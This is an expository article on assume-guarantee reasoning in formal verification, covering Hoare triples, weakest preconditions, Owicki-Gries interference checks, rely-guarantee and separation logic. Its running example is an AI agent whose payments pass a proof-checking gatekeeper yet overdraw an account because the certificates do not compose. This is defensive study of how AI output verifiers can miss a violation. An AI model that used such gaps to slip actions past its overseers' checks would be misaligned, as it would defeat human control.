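# Assume-guarantee reasoning and why verified components fail to compose

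## What it means to verify a part and to compose parts

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a way to prove that a system behaves correctly by proving things about its parts separately. Engineers prove a statement about each part under explicit assumptions about the rest, then try to combine those statements into one about the whole system. The method belongs to formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish that hardware or software does what its designers specified. It grew out of work in the late 1960s on proving small programs correct, and researchers have since applied it to operating systems, databases and, more recently, AI systems that act on their own. In all of these areas, the combination can fail even when every separate proof is correct.

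The main reason to split a system is size. Someone can prove a statement about a component with ten possible states by checking all ten, but ten such components running together can have ten billion joint states. Different teams also write the parts and replace them at different times, and a bank would rather not redo its whole proof because one team changed one module.

### States, traces and specifications

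A proof requires a precise description of the system. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (2024) presents the form he settled on after years of writing algorithms, the state machine. A *state* assigns values to variables. A state machine consists of a set of states, its possible starting states, a rule for which states may follow which, and a condition on which steps must eventually happen. For example, an account might have a single variable, its balance, which starts at 100 and changes with every payment or deposit. One run of the account yields a sequence of states, such as 100, 40, 90, called a *trace*.

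For an AI agent, it is often more convenient to record actions than states. He, Desai and colleagues (2026) do this in *SOTERIA*, a system that checks AI agents' plans before they act. Their trace lists the outside programs the agent has invoked, with the inputs and result of each. Recording actions instead of states makes little difference as long as one can work out the states from the actions.

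A *specification* separates the acceptable traces from the rest. For a piece of program that runs and then stops, the simplest kind consists of a *precondition*, which must hold before the program starts, and a *postcondition*, which must hold when it stops. Robert Floyd published a method for proving such specifications in 1967. His proofs establish *partial correctness*, which means that if the precondition holds at the start, the program can stop only in a state where the postcondition holds. It is called partial because a program that never stops also meets this definition.

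Other specifications concern the whole run. An *invariant* is a statement that must be true in every state of every trace, such as "the balance is at least 20". We can prove one without inspecting every trace by showing that the statement is true at the start and that each possible step preserves it. A statement proved this way is an inductive invariant in Lamport's sense. Each step must preserve it from *any* state in which it is true, including states that the system can never reach.

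Suppose the account starts at 100 and the bank permits exactly one payment of 60. The balance goes from 100 to 40 and stays there, so it is always at least 20. Yet the step-by-step proof of this fails, because a balance of 50 is also at least 20, and a payment of 60 from 50 leaves minus 10. To repair the proof, one must strengthen the statement to say that either the payment has not happened and the balance is 100, or it has happened and the balance is 40. Every step preserves this stronger statement, which implies that the balance is at least 20. Unlike the original, it includes the history of the run, namely whether the payment has happened.

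### Safety and liveness

"The balance never falls below 20" is a *safety property*, and "Every invoice eventually gets its money" is a *liveness property*. Lamport introduced both terms to the study of programs in his 1977 paper *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, borrowing them from Petri nets, a graphical notation for concurrent systems. He needed replacements for partial correctness and termination because few multiprocess programs are supposed to stop.

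The exact definitions came later. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states (a run that stops repeats its last state for ever) and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if all its executions lie in the set. A property $P$ is a safety property if every violation happens at some identifiable point, after which nothing can mend it:

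$$\forall \sigma:\ \sigma \not\models P \ \Rightarrow\ \exists i\ \forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \not\models P$$

Here $\sigma$ is an execution, $\sigma_i$ its first $i$ states, $\beta$ any infinite continuation, and $\models$ means "has the property". For the trace 100, 40, minus 20, the point comes at the third state. A later deposit can refill the account, but the balance will still have been below 20. Liveness is the opposite case, in which no finite beginning $\alpha$ is ever hopeless:

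$$\forall \alpha\ \exists \beta:\ \alpha\beta \models P$$

However long an invoice has been lying there, the money could still arrive tomorrow.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and in practice one usually wants some of each. A checker that refuses every payment always keeps the account above its minimum balance, but it never pays a supplier. He et al. make roughly this split when they require an agent to have both conformance (it breaks no rule) and utility (it gets the task done).

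The distinction also determines what an observer can learn by watching a system run. An observer only ever sees a finite beginning of the trace. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, work out which beginnings are definitive, meaning that no continuation could change the answer. For "the bad state is never reached", the observer can stop as soon as the bad state appears, because the answer is then permanently no. While the account is still open and further payments are possible, watching cannot establish that the answer is yes. A guarantee about the future has to come from a proof about which steps can occur.

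In AI research, "safety" usually covers much more than it does in Alpern and Schneider's strict sense. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that they instead use the word for the most important specifications of correct behaviour in general.

### Why a proof about a part has an "if" in it

A *component* is any part of a system that somebody specifies and checks on its own, such as a single step, a function, a process, a database transaction or a whole agent. Its *environment* is everything outside it that can affect it, including the other components. For a payment, the environment is whatever set the balance before the payment began.

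Because a component's behavior depends on its environment, a proof about it nearly always yields a conditional statement. For a payment of 60, the statement might be that if the balance is at least 80 before, it is at least 20 after, since $b \ge 80$ gives $b - 60 \ge 20$. The "if" half is the *assumption*, the "then" half is the *guarantee*, and the pair is the component's *contract*. From a balance of 79, the same payment leaves 19. The contract is still true, because a conditional does not become false when its "if" half fails, but it guarantees nothing about the result.

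To *compose* components is to put them together and derive a statement about the result. They can run in sequence, with each starting in the state where the previous one stopped. Suppose a deposit of 60 has the contract that if the balance is at least 20 before, it is at least 80 after. If the payment runs after the deposit, the deposit guarantees exactly what the payment assumes, so a prover can remove that assumption. Logicians call this *discharging* the assumption. The pair then has its own contract, which is that if the balance is at least 20 before the deposit, it is at least 20 after the payment. Something outside the pair must still discharge the pair's assumption. Because the pair guarantees the same minimum balance that it assumes, any number of these pairs can be chained.

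Components can also run side by side, with their steps interleaved in an order that isn't fixed beforehand. A match at the handover is then not enough. If one process relies on a fact about the balance, that fact must still hold after every step that any other process might take in the meantime. Lamport calls this extra condition interference freedom. He notes that a proof about a sequential program can be split into independent proofs about its statements, whereas with several processes, the condition on a statement in one depends on the assertions in the proofs of the others.

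### Two payments of 60

The account from the earlier example holds 100 and must never fall below 20. An AI agent proposes two payments of 60. The agent here is a language model that acts by invoking outside programs, and each such action is a *tool call*. A *gatekeeper* between the agent and the bank checks each proposed action and lets it run only if it comes with a valid *certificate*, which is checkable evidence that the action meets a stated specification.

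The word comes from *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research + Invention Agency. There it means an AI system that works out the real-world consequences of what another AI system does and keeps that system within agreed limits. The core of the proposal is narrower, a safeguard that checks proofs, which the AI model itself may supply. This is sound because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code, and nobody has to trust or understand the system that found the proof.

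The agent submits its two payments together, each with a certificate. The gatekeeper reads the balance, which is 100. The first certificate proves that if the balance is at least 80 before the payment, it is at least 20 after. The proof is correct and 100 is at least 80, so the gatekeeper approves the payment. The second certificate is identical, so the gatekeeper checks it against the same balance of 100 and approves that payment too. When the payments run, the first takes the balance from 100 to 40, and the second takes it from 40 to minus 20.

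No certificate was false. The second payment's certificate covers starting balances of 80 and above, but the payment started from 40, so an outcome of minus 20 does not contradict it. The gatekeeper's comparison was also correct, because the balance was at least 80 when the gatekeeper read it. But nobody checked whether the balance would be at least 80 when the second payment started. Only the first payment determined that balance, and its guarantee of "at least 20" does not imply "at least 80". Hoare logic, which dates from 1969, has a rule for joining two steps that does not allow these two to be joined as they stand.

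If the gatekeeper read the balance again before the second payment, it would find 40 and refuse. This works in the toy case, provided that nothing else touches the account between the reading and the payment. But it is only another way of checking the condition where it matters, and it comes late. The first 60 has already gone, and if it went to a subscription and the second payment was the rent, the agent has kept to the floor but handled the task badly. He et al. describe the same problem with run-time checks, where earlier actions may already have left the agent unable to recover when the block comes.

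### Checking the outputs in place of the AI

The question matters for AI because several proposals would certify an AI system's outputs instead of proving something about the system itself. Dalrymple and colleagues propose an architecture with a world model (a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world), a safety specification and a verifier that must approve every output. Their guarantee can hold even if nobody can interpret the AI inside. *Containment Verification* (2026) moves the proof to the software framework between the AI and the outside world, and covers only properties that can be expressed in terms of the action, the event at the boundary and the state of the system. A minimum balance is such a property, as long as that state is the one in which the payment runs.

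He and colleagues consider agents in customer service, software engineering and office automation, where a task takes many tool calls and the effects are difficult or impossible to reverse. Their example contract for a payment tool requires a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantees a confirmation number. It constrains each call independently of the rest of the trace, so an agent could satisfy it every time and still drain the account. They therefore add rules about the whole sequence, as do other recent contract schemes for agents.

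Dalrymple and colleagues suggest shortening the period for which an output needs verifying, because short periods are easier to verify. That seems right, but each time a period is split, what one proof guarantees at the end has to satisfy what the next proof assumes at the start. They also recommend compositional reasoning, which breaks the proof obligation for the whole system into obligations on its components. They name as an obstacle that many AI components have no formal specification, which leaves a prover with no contract to compose.

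It is unclear how soon gatekeepers will be common. In *Safeguarded AI*, a rewritten thesis for the same British programme, Ammann judged in May 2026 that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow was less likely than before. The programme has moved £18 million set aside for training models into tools that fleets of AI agents could use to produce formally verified software and models in bulk. Each of those products would come with its own assumptions, which someone would have to discharge.

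## Hoare logic and the assertion needed between two steps, from 1969

The simplest environment a step can have is the step that ran just before it. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, drew a program as a flowchart, attached a proposition to every arrow, and required a separate proof for each box. Each proof must show that if the proposition on the arrow into the box is true, the one on the arrow out will be true when the program leaves the box, if it ever does. By induction on the number of boxes executed, if the proposition is true where the program starts, the one where it exits will also be true. Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, trace the idea to a 1949 talk in which Alan Turing wanted programmers to write down assertions "which can be checked individually".

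In 1969 the British computer scientist Tony Hoare adapted the method from flowcharts to program text in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*. Most later work on composing proofs either uses his rules or responds to their limits.

### Triples and rules

Hoare's basic statement is a *triple*, which people now write as

$$\{P\}\ C\ \{Q\}$$

A Hoare triple means that if the precondition $P$ is true before the program $C$ starts, the postcondition $Q$ is true when $C$ finishes. The triple is a contract, with $P$ as the assumption and $Q$ as the guarantee.

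A triple covers only the runs that finish, so it expresses partial correctness. Hoare's worked example divides $x$ by $y$ by repeated subtraction. He proves, with no precondition, that if the program finishes, it has the right quotient and a remainder smaller than $y$. The proof is correct even for $y = 0$, because the program then subtracts zero forever and never finishes. *Total correctness* adds the requirement that the program does finish. Floyd proved this by finding a quantity that every step decreases and that cannot decrease indefinitely. In the division program, the remainder is such a quantity, provided that $y$ is positive.

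Three of Hoare's rules are enough for programs without loops. The assignment rule covers a step that gives a variable $x$ the value of an expression $t$:

$$\{Q[x := t]\}\ x := t\ \{Q\}$$

The notation $Q[x := t]$ means $Q$ with $t$ written in place of $x$. A prover uses the rule backwards, starting from what should be true afterwards. Let $b$ be the account balance and let *pay* be the step $b := b - 60$. For $b \ge 20$ to hold after *pay*, $b - 60 \ge 20$ must hold before it.

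The consequence rule allows a prover to swap assertions for others that logic connects to them. Everything above the line has to be established first, and what stands below then follows:

$$\frac{P \to P_1 \qquad \{P_1\}\ C\ \{Q_1\} \qquad Q_1 \to Q}{\{P\}\ C\ \{Q\}}$$

So a precondition can always be stronger than necessary, and a postcondition can always be weaker than what could be proved. Since $b \ge 80$ implies $b - 60 \ge 20$, the rule gives the payment's contract, $\{b \ge 80\}\ \mathit{pay}\ \{b \ge 20\}$.

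The composition rule joins two steps:

$$\frac{\{P\}\ C_1\ \{R\} \qquad \{R\}\ C_2\ \{Q\}}{\{P\}\ C_1;\,C_2\ \{Q\}}$$

The *intermediate assertion* $R$ appears in both triples but not in the conclusion. The first step must ensure it, and the second requires it. Hoare wrote that the result of the first part must be "identical with" the precondition of the second, but the consequence rule relaxes this, so the first step's postcondition only has to imply the second step's precondition.

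### Why the payment does not chain with itself

The composition rule does not apply to two payments in a row, because the first payment's postcondition, $b \ge 20$, does not imply the second's precondition, $b \ge 80$. The postcondition is true, and it is the strongest one possible given the precondition, since a payment of 60 from a balance of at least 80 can end at any balance from 20 upwards. A stronger postcondition would therefore require a stronger precondition.

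The proof can fail even when the payments are harmless. From a balance of 200, the two payments leave 140 and then 80, well above the minimum. But the contract is the same as before, so the proof fails at the same place. A gatekeeper that combines these contracts by Hoare's rule, with no other information about the first payment, must refuse the pair at 200 as well as at 100. This is still safer than checking both certificates against the starting balance, which the composition rule does not allow because $R$ must hold after the first step.

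### Computing the precondition backwards

Instead of guessing an $R$, one can calculate it. Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, defined the *weakest precondition* $wp(C, Q)$ as the condition that is true of exactly those starting states from which $C$ is certain to finish with $Q$ true. Hoare's preconditions only had to be sufficient, and they left open whether the program finishes. Dijkstra's are both necessary and sufficient, and they include finishing. His rule for two steps in sequence is

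$$wp(C_1;\,C_2,\ Q) = wp(C_1,\ wp(C_2, Q))$$

For the two payments, the calculation starts from the goal and moves left:

$$wp(\mathit{pay},\ b \ge 20) = (b \ge 80)$$

$$wp(\mathit{pay};\,\mathit{pay},\ b \ge 20) = wp(\mathit{pay},\ b \ge 80) = (b \ge 140)$$

The account needs 140 at the start, and the intermediate assertion is $b \ge 80$. Each further payment adds 60 to the requirement, because $wp(\mathit{pay},\ b \ge 20 + 60k)$ is $b \ge 20 + 60(k+1)$. By induction, $n$ payments need

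$$b \ge 20 + 60n$$

The first payment's certificate should therefore have been a proof of $\{b \ge 140\}\ \mathit{pay}\ \{b \ge 80\}$. With that certificate, a gatekeeper that reads a balance of 100 stops the sequence before any money leaves the account. If the first payment is a subscription and the second is the rent, the agent can still drop the subscription and pay the rent.

But this certificate is right only if a second payment follows. For a single payment it is far too strict, and it would block a harmless 60 from a balance of 100. A more useful certificate gives the starting balance a name, say $B$, and relates the end to the beginning:

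$$\{b = B\}\ \mathit{pay}\ \{b = B - 60\}$$

This holds for every $B$. When $B$ is 100, the second payment would start from 40, so the gatekeeper refuses it, but both payments can go ahead when $B$ is 200.

A weakest precondition guarantees only that the final state meets the goal, whereas the bank's minimum balance applies to every state on the way. Suppose a payment of 60 is followed by a deposit of 60. Working backwards from $b \ge 20$, the deposit needs $b \ge -40$, and the payment then needs only $b \ge 20$. An account that starts at 20 also ends at 20, but its balance falls to −40 in between. To rule that out, the prover has to strengthen the intermediate assertion to $b \ge 20$, which raises the requirement at the start to $b \ge 80$. The problem doesn't arise in a series of payments without deposits, because the last balance is also the lowest.

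### Contracts for callers not yet written

A *procedure* is a named piece of program that other parts can call. Hoare proposed in 1969 that the proof of a procedure's precondition and postcondition should serve as a lemma in the proof of every program that calls it. In *Soundness and Completeness of an Axiom System for Program Verification*, Cook (1978) designed his rules so that a prover handles the procedure's body once and then adapts the result to the values in each call. He rejected a simpler rule because it would have required a new proof about the body whenever those values changed.

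The caller must prove the precondition at the point of the call, and may then assume the postcondition and nothing else about what the procedure did. As Hoare pointed out, one can therefore replace a procedure with any other that meets the same specification, and the callers' proofs still hold. The drawback is that a caller cannot use a fact that is true of the current version but missing from the specification.

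For the payment the price is steep. Apt and Olderog give a formula for the weakest precondition that a caller can derive from a contract $\{P\}\ C\ \{Q\}$ alone, when the caller wants $R$ to hold afterwards. For a program whose only variable is $b$, it is

$$W = \forall y\,\big(\forall u\,(P \to Q[b := y]) \to R[b := y]\big)$$

Here $y$ ranges over possible final balances, and $u$ stands for any extra names in the contract, such as $B$. $R$ must hold for every final balance the contract allows. Take the contract $\{b \ge 80\}\ \mathit{pay}\ \{b \ge 20\}$ and let $R$ be $b \ge 80$, as the second payment requires. The contract allows a final balance of 50 from any starting balance, and 50 violates $R$, so $W$ is false everywhere. Even from a balance of a million, a caller with only this contract cannot prove that a second payment is safe. If the contract is $\{b = B\}\ \mathit{pay}\ \{b = B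 - 60\}$ instead, the only final balance it allows is $b - 60$, and $W$ is $b \ge 140$, the same as the weakest precondition calculated from the program.

In the 1980s Bertrand Meyer developed *design by contract*, a method of software design based on dividing duties between caller and procedure. In his programming language Eiffel, a procedure states its precondition in a "require" clause and its postcondition in an "ensure" clause, and the system can check both while the program runs. A violated precondition indicates a mistake in the caller, and a violated postcondition indicates one in the procedure. By that standard the agent is at fault for the overdraft, because it started a payment at a balance of 40 when the contract required 80. Hoare's consequence rule, applied to software updates, lets a revised procedure require less and ensure more than the original, but not require more or ensure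 less.

A contract is hard to write because most of its callers don't exist yet. "At least 20 remains" shows that this one payment respects the minimum, but it doesn't help a later caller who needs to know whether the rent is still affordable. The exact contract $b = B - 60$ serves both, but if the bank introduces a fee of 1 per payment, it becomes false and every proof that relied on it fails. The looser $b \ge B - 65$ would still hold. Callers would then have to budget for 65 per payment, so $n$ payments would need $20 + 65n$, and a slack of 5 that hardly matters for one payment adds up to 500 over a hundred. No general rule determines how much slack to leave. Writing good contracts still takes skill, though researchers have recently also tried to have language models do it.

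A contract must also state what a step leaves unchanged. Apt and Olderog describe an invariance rule, by which any assertion about variables that $C$ does not change remains true across $C$. If the payment changes only the current account, a fact about the savings account alone still holds afterwards. The rule is sound only if different names refer to different things. The later *frame rule* handles programs with shared memory, where they may not. Suppose a transfer procedure takes 60 from one account and adds 60 to another, and its contract gives the new balances as $F - 60$ and $T + 60$. If someone calls it with the same account in both places, $F$ and $T$ are the same number and the contract gives that account two different final balances. One can prove anything from this contradiction, so Cook requires the variables that a call can change to be distinct. Such restrictions are easy to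 get wrong. He remarks that published rules for procedure calls usually had technical bugs, as did earlier versions of his own paper.

Some assumptions are about the machine a program runs on. Hoare considers a toy computer on which the only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Depending on how its designers treat overflow, adding 1 to 3 can give no result, 3 again, or 0. If it gives 0, depositing 1 into an account that holds 3 would empty it. Hoare advises programmers who depend on one of these behaviours to list it among the program's preconditions, so that anyone who moves the program to another machine can see which proofs are affected.

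### Loops

In a loop, the end of one pass is the beginning of the next, so the intermediate assertion has to be the same on both sides. Hoare's rule for loops asks for an assertion $I$, the *loop invariant*, that each pass preserves:

$$\frac{\{I \wedge G\}\ C\ \{I\}}{\{I\}\ \textbf{while}\ G\ \textbf{do}\ C\ \{I \wedge \neg G\}}$$

Here $G$ is the condition for another pass. If a loop keeps paying 60 as long as the balance is at least 80, the invariant $b \ge 20$ works, and the rule gives a final balance between 20 and 79. One can calculate the assertions between steps that run in sequence, but finding the invariant usually takes some thought. Floyd suggested that a programmer could label the entrances of a flowchart and one arrow in each innermost loop, and leave the remaining labels to a machine. Dijkstra thought that loops required "the invention" of an invariant.

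### When a suitable assertion exists

A true triple about a whole sequence may still have no $R$ that proves it. Cook worked out when this can happen. The assertion language may be unable to express $R$. Also, no proof system can prove every true triple for programs with ordinary arithmetic, a limit unrelated to the assertion between steps. The triple $\{\textit{true}\}\ C\ \{\textit{false}\}$ is true exactly when $C$ doesn't finish on any input, so such a system would let a computer list all the programs that never finish, and no computer can do that for these programs.

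To see how much of this is due to Hoare's rules, Cook assumed that neither obstacle existed. The prover may look up any true statement about numbers. The assertion language is also *expressive*, meaning that for every precondition $P$ and program $C$ it has a formula true of exactly the states in which $C$ can finish after starting from $P$. Cook proved that every true triple then has a proof by his Hoare-style rules, a result called *relative completeness*. For two steps in sequence, the argument takes $R$ to be that formula for $P$ and $C_1$. The first triple is true by the choice of $R$. The second is true because $R$ holds only in states that $C_1$ can reach from $P$, and the triple for the whole sequence ensures that $C_2$ takes those states to $Q$. For a payment that starts from exactly 100, this $R$ is $b = 40$.

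The language of arithmetic is expressive if it has both addition and multiplication, but not if it has only addition. For $n$ bank payments of 60, the requirement $b \ge 20 + 60n$ can be written with addition alone, because $60n$ is $n$ added up sixty times. If the payment amount $a$ can also vary, the requirement becomes $b \ge 20 + an$, which no formula with only addition can express.

So for steps like these, a suitable intermediate assertion is sure to exist as long as the language includes multiplication. But Cook's argument lets the prover inspect the first step and choose $R$ to fit. A gatekeeper that receives finished certificates can only use what follows from the postcondition written earlier, perhaps for a different purpose. For $b \ge 20$, that was not enough from any starting balance.

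Cook's theorem also had a flaw as first published, which Apt and Olderog explain with a short program. One block creates a private variable, sets it to 1 and ends. The next block creates its own private variable and, without setting it, copies its value into $y$. In Cook's mathematical model of the language, the new variable started with the value the old one had left, so $y$ always ended up as 1. This was true in the model but could not be proved, because no assertion between the blocks could mention the storage that held the 1. In a 1981 correction, Cook proposed either giving each new variable unused storage or starting all new variables at a fixed value.

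## Proofs that a concurrent program can disturb, from 1976

Hoare's composition rule works because one step finishes before the next begins, but the steps of concurrent processes that share memory can overlap.

In the standard example, a shared variable $x$ starts at 0 and two processes each add 1 to it. On its own, each process has the same correct triple:

$$\{x = 0\}\ x := x + 1\ \{x = 1\}$$

When the two processes run in parallel, $x$ ends at 2. Joining the preconditions of the two triples with "and", and the postconditions likewise, would prove that $x$ ends at 1. Whichever process goes second starts from 1, so its precondition is false. The process that goes first does reach 1, but the second addition makes the first one's postcondition false before both have finished. Each proof is correct for its process running alone, but neither describes the parallel run.

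All this assumes that an addition is a single indivisible step. Computers often read $x$, add 1 and write the result back in separate steps, so if both processes read 0 before either writes, $x$ ends at 1. Two overlapping payments of 60 could likewise both read a balance of 100 and write 40, leaving a recorded balance of 40 after 120 had gone out. Making each addition indivisible prevents this lost update but does not fix the proofs.

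### Checking each proof against the other program

Owicki and Gries (1976), in *An Axiomatic Proof Technique for Parallel Programs I*, kept the separate proofs and added a test. A prover first treats each process as a sequential program and writes an assertion before every statement and another at the end. The prover then checks that no statement in one process can falsify an assertion in the other's proof. For an assertion $A$ in one proof and an indivisible statement $T$ of the other process, the check is

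$$\{A \wedge \mathrm{pre}(T)\}\ T\ \{A\}$$

where $\mathrm{pre}(T)$ is the assertion just before $T$ in its own proof. If every check succeeds, the proofs are *interference-free*, and joining the triples with "and" is sound.

The two additions fail the test because each one makes the other's precondition, $x = 0$, false. The postcondition $x = 1$ passes, but only because its check covers just the case where $x$ is both 1 and 0, which is impossible. So the assertion to repair is $x = 0$.

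Owicki and Gries recommend weakening an assertion until the other process can no longer falsify it. In their example, one process adds 1 to $x$ and the other adds 2. For the process that adds 1, the assertion can be "$x$ is 0 or 2" before its step and "$x$ is 1 or 3" after. For the other, it can be "$x$ is 0 or 1" before and "$x$ is 2 or 3" after. All four checks succeed, and the only value that satisfies both postconditions is 3.

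This doesn't work when both processes add 1. Each precondition has to allow 0. Since the other process may then add 1, each must also allow 1, and by the same argument 2, 3 and every later number, so the proof can show only that $x$ is at least 1. It fails because you can't tell from a value of 1 which process has done its addition, whereas with steps of 1 and 2 you can tell from every value.

*Auxiliary variables* supply the missing information. They exist only for the proof, and the program never uses them to decide anything or to compute its real variables. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ start at 0 and record how much each process has added. The first process now sets $x$ to $x + 1$ and $a_1$ to 1 in one indivisible step, with this proof:

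$$\{a_1 = 0 \wedge x = a_2\}\ \ x, a_1 := x + 1, 1\ \ \{a_1 = 1 \wedge x = 1 + a_2\}$$

The second process has the same proof with the indices exchanged. If it takes its step while the first is still waiting, both preconditions are true, so $x$, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are all 0. The step sets $x$ and $a_2$ to 1, so $x = a_2$ still holds. If the first process has already finished, the step takes $x$ from 1 to 2 and $a_2$ from 0 to 1, so $x = 1 + a_2$ still holds. The other two checks are symmetric. At the end both auxiliary variables are 1 and $x$ is 2. Deleting the auxiliary variables doesn't change $x$, so the result also holds for the original program.

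In *Control Predicates Are Better than Dummy Variables for Representing Program Control*, Lamport preferred assertions that refer directly to the point each process has reached over dummy variables. With either, the proof of one process has to mention the progress of the other.

### The number of checks

A process with $k$ statements in a row has $k + 1$ assertions, and every statement of the other process must preserve each of them. Two such processes need $2k(k+1)$ checks, which is 4 for the additions and 220 for processes of ten statements. With $n$ processes the number is $n(n-1)k(k+1)$, or 9,900 for ten processes of ten statements.

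This still takes far less work than examining every possible order of execution, since two processes of ten steps can interleave in 184,756 ways. Most checks are trivial because the statement changes nothing that the assertion mentions. Owicki and Gries verify a program in which one process searches the even positions of a list for the first positive entry and the other searches the odd positions. Only one assignment in each process can affect the other's assertions.

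The greater difficulty is that the checks need the text of the other program and the assertions inside its proof. The method is therefore not *compositional*, meaning that one cannot verify a process once, from its own contract, and then combine it with any partner that meets its own contract. If someone changes a statement in one process, the proofs of all the processes that run beside it need checking again. Jones, in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (1983), objected that a final test of this kind could expose a wrong assumption after people had built a good deal of work on it. He wanted to settle whether the processes could coexist before anyone developed them.

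### Rely and guarantee

Cliff Jones, then at Oxford, introduced his alternative in 1981. He added two conditions to the precondition and postcondition. A *rely-condition* $R$ limits the changes the environment may make while the process runs, and a *guarantee-condition* $G$ limits the changes the process itself may make. Each relates the states before and after a change, so "the balance never falls" becomes $b' \ge b$, where $b'$ is the later value. Both must permit a step that changes nothing, and a series of permitted changes must itself be permitted.

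Jones takes a specification without a rely-condition to assume that nothing else changes the state. The payment's original contract, $\{b \ge 80\}\ \mathit{pay}\ \{b \ge 20\}$, depends on this unstated assumption.

Every assertion in a process's proof must now be *stable* under its rely-condition:

$$\forall s, s':\ A(s) \wedge R(s, s') \rightarrow A(s')$$

In words, if $A$ is true, it remains true after any change the environment is permitted to make. If other processes may only make deposits, then $b \ge 80$ is stable, but $b = 100$ is not. The exact contract that was best for chaining payments in sequence starts from $b = B$, so it is one of the easiest to disturb.

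Stability also complicates Hoare's consequence rule. *Compositional Verification of Concurrency Using Past-Time Temporal Epistemic Logic* (2025) proves that joining stable assertions with "and" or "or" gives a stable assertion, but a logical consequence of a stable assertion need not be stable. Deposits preserve $b \ge 80$, which implies $b \ne 50$, yet a deposit of 10 can take a balance from 40 to 50. A prover who weakens an assertion therefore has to check its stability again.

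Write $C : (P, R, G, Q)$, in the notation of Amadio (2025), in *Operational methods in semantics*, for a process with all four conditions. In a common modern form, the parallel rule is

$$\frac{C_1 : (P_1,\ R \vee G_2,\ G_1,\ Q_1) \qquad C_2 : (P_2,\ R \vee G_1,\ G_2,\ Q_2)}{C_1 \parallel C_2 : (P_1 \wedge P_2,\ R,\ G_1 \vee G_2,\ Q_1 \wedge Q_2)}$$

Each process must tolerate whatever the outside world may do ($R$) and whatever the other process may do. The pair may do anything that either process may do. This rule is sound, though circular in that each proof assumes the other process's guarantee, because neither process can be the first to break its guarantee. Other circular rules need more care.

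For the two additions, the first process can rely on the second to leave $a_1$ alone and to change $x$ and $a_2$ by the same amount:

$$R_1:\quad a_1' = a_1\ \wedge\ x' - a_2' = x - a_2$$

Its assertions are $a_1 = 0 \wedge x = a_2$ before and $a_1 = 1 \wedge x = 1 + a_2$ after. Both are stable because they constrain only $a_1$ and the difference $x - a_2$. It guarantees that it leaves $a_2$ alone and changes $x$ and $a_1$ by the same amount, which is what the second process relies on. The postconditions again give $x = 2$, but this time the first proof never uses the second program's text. If the second process instead added 1 five times and kept count in $a_2$, the proof about the first process would still hold, and the final value of $x$ would be 6.

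The bank payments show the benefit more plainly. If each payment's contract has the rely-condition $b' \ge b$, the contracts do not allow two payments to run together, because a payment lowers the balance and so cannot guarantee $b' \ge b$. A gatekeeper could detect the conflict from the contracts before any money moved, but it would also refuse the pair when the balance is 1,000. To allow the pair when there is enough money, each contract could let the other payment take at most 60 in total, with an auxiliary variable recording the amount taken. The account must then start with at least 140, as in Dijkstra's calculation for payments in sequence.

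*Reasoning about concurrent loops and recursion with rely-guarantee rules* (Hayes, Meinicke and Jones, 2025) lists four ways in which interference can invalidate Hoare's loop rule. Another process can falsify the invariant, increase the quantity that was supposed to shrink, make the loop's condition false before the body starts, or make it true again on exit. A loop that pays 60 while the balance is at least 80 can have the third problem, since a withdrawal can arrive between the test and the payment. The paper's rules also drop the usual assumption that a process evaluates a whole expression in one indivisible step. Hayes, Meinicke and Jones checked all their theorems in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

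The conditions still have to be found, and Tobler and Smith (2026), in *Generating Rely-Guarantee Conditions with the Conditional-Writes Domain*, compute them automatically in a restricted form that records when a process may write to each variable but not what it writes. Their analysis derives a guarantee for each process, combines the guarantees of the others into its rely-condition, weakens that process's assertions to account for interference, and repeats until nothing changes. In their small example, it discovers that one process changes $x$ only when another variable, $z$, is 1. Conditions in this form are too weak to prove $x = 2$ for the two additions, because that proof depends on the amount added.

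Jones considered his 1983 rules less stable than the rules for sequential programs, had tried them only on a narrow class of problems, and had no treatment of deadlock, in which processes wait for each other forever. The rely-condition also has to cover every piece of shared state that the proof uses, even when no other process accesses it.

### Memory that only one process owns

John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn, Samin Ishtiaq and Hongseok Yang developed *separation logic* around 2000, at first for sequential programs that access memory through addresses. The assertion $\ell \mapsto v$ means that the memory cell at address $\ell$ exists and holds the value $v$. The *separating conjunction* $P * Q$ means that the memory splits into two parts that share no cells, with $P$ true of one part and $Q$ true of the other.

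This solves the problem of a caller passing the same account twice to the transfer procedure. If the precondition is $\mathit{from} \mapsto F * \mathit{to} \mapsto T$, the two addresses must differ, because a single cell cannot lie in both parts. Cook had to impose distinctness as a side condition on procedure calls, but here it is part of the assertion.

A triple in separation logic also has a stronger meaning. Besides ensuring $Q$, the program $C$ may use only the memory that $P$ describes and any memory that $C$ itself allocates. That makes the *frame rule* sound:

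$$\frac{\{P\}\ C\ \{Q\}}{\{P * F\}\ C\ \{Q * F\}}$$

$F$ describes the frame, the memory that $C$ leaves alone. The only side condition is that $C$ must not assign to any ordinary variable that appears in $F$. A proof about a payment from one account therefore extends to a bank with a million accounts without listing the other 999,999 as unchanged.

O'Hearn carried the idea over to concurrent programs, adapting an approach that Hoare had taken to parallel programs in 1972:

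$$\frac{\{P_1\}\ C_1\ \{Q_1\} \qquad \{P_2\}\ C_2\ \{Q_2\}}{\{P_1 * P_2\}\ C_1 \parallel C_2\ \{Q_1 * Q_2\}}$$

This is the tempting rule from the beginning of the section, with $*$ in place of "and". It needs no interference check because each process owns the memory described by its precondition. Neither process can write to the other's cells, so neither can falsify an assertion about them. Ordinary variables are outside this memory, so a side condition still forbids each process to change those that the other's proof mentions. Reynolds found a counterexample to the soundness of an earlier, unpublished version of the logic, and Stephen Brookes then used a mathematical model to prove the published version sound.

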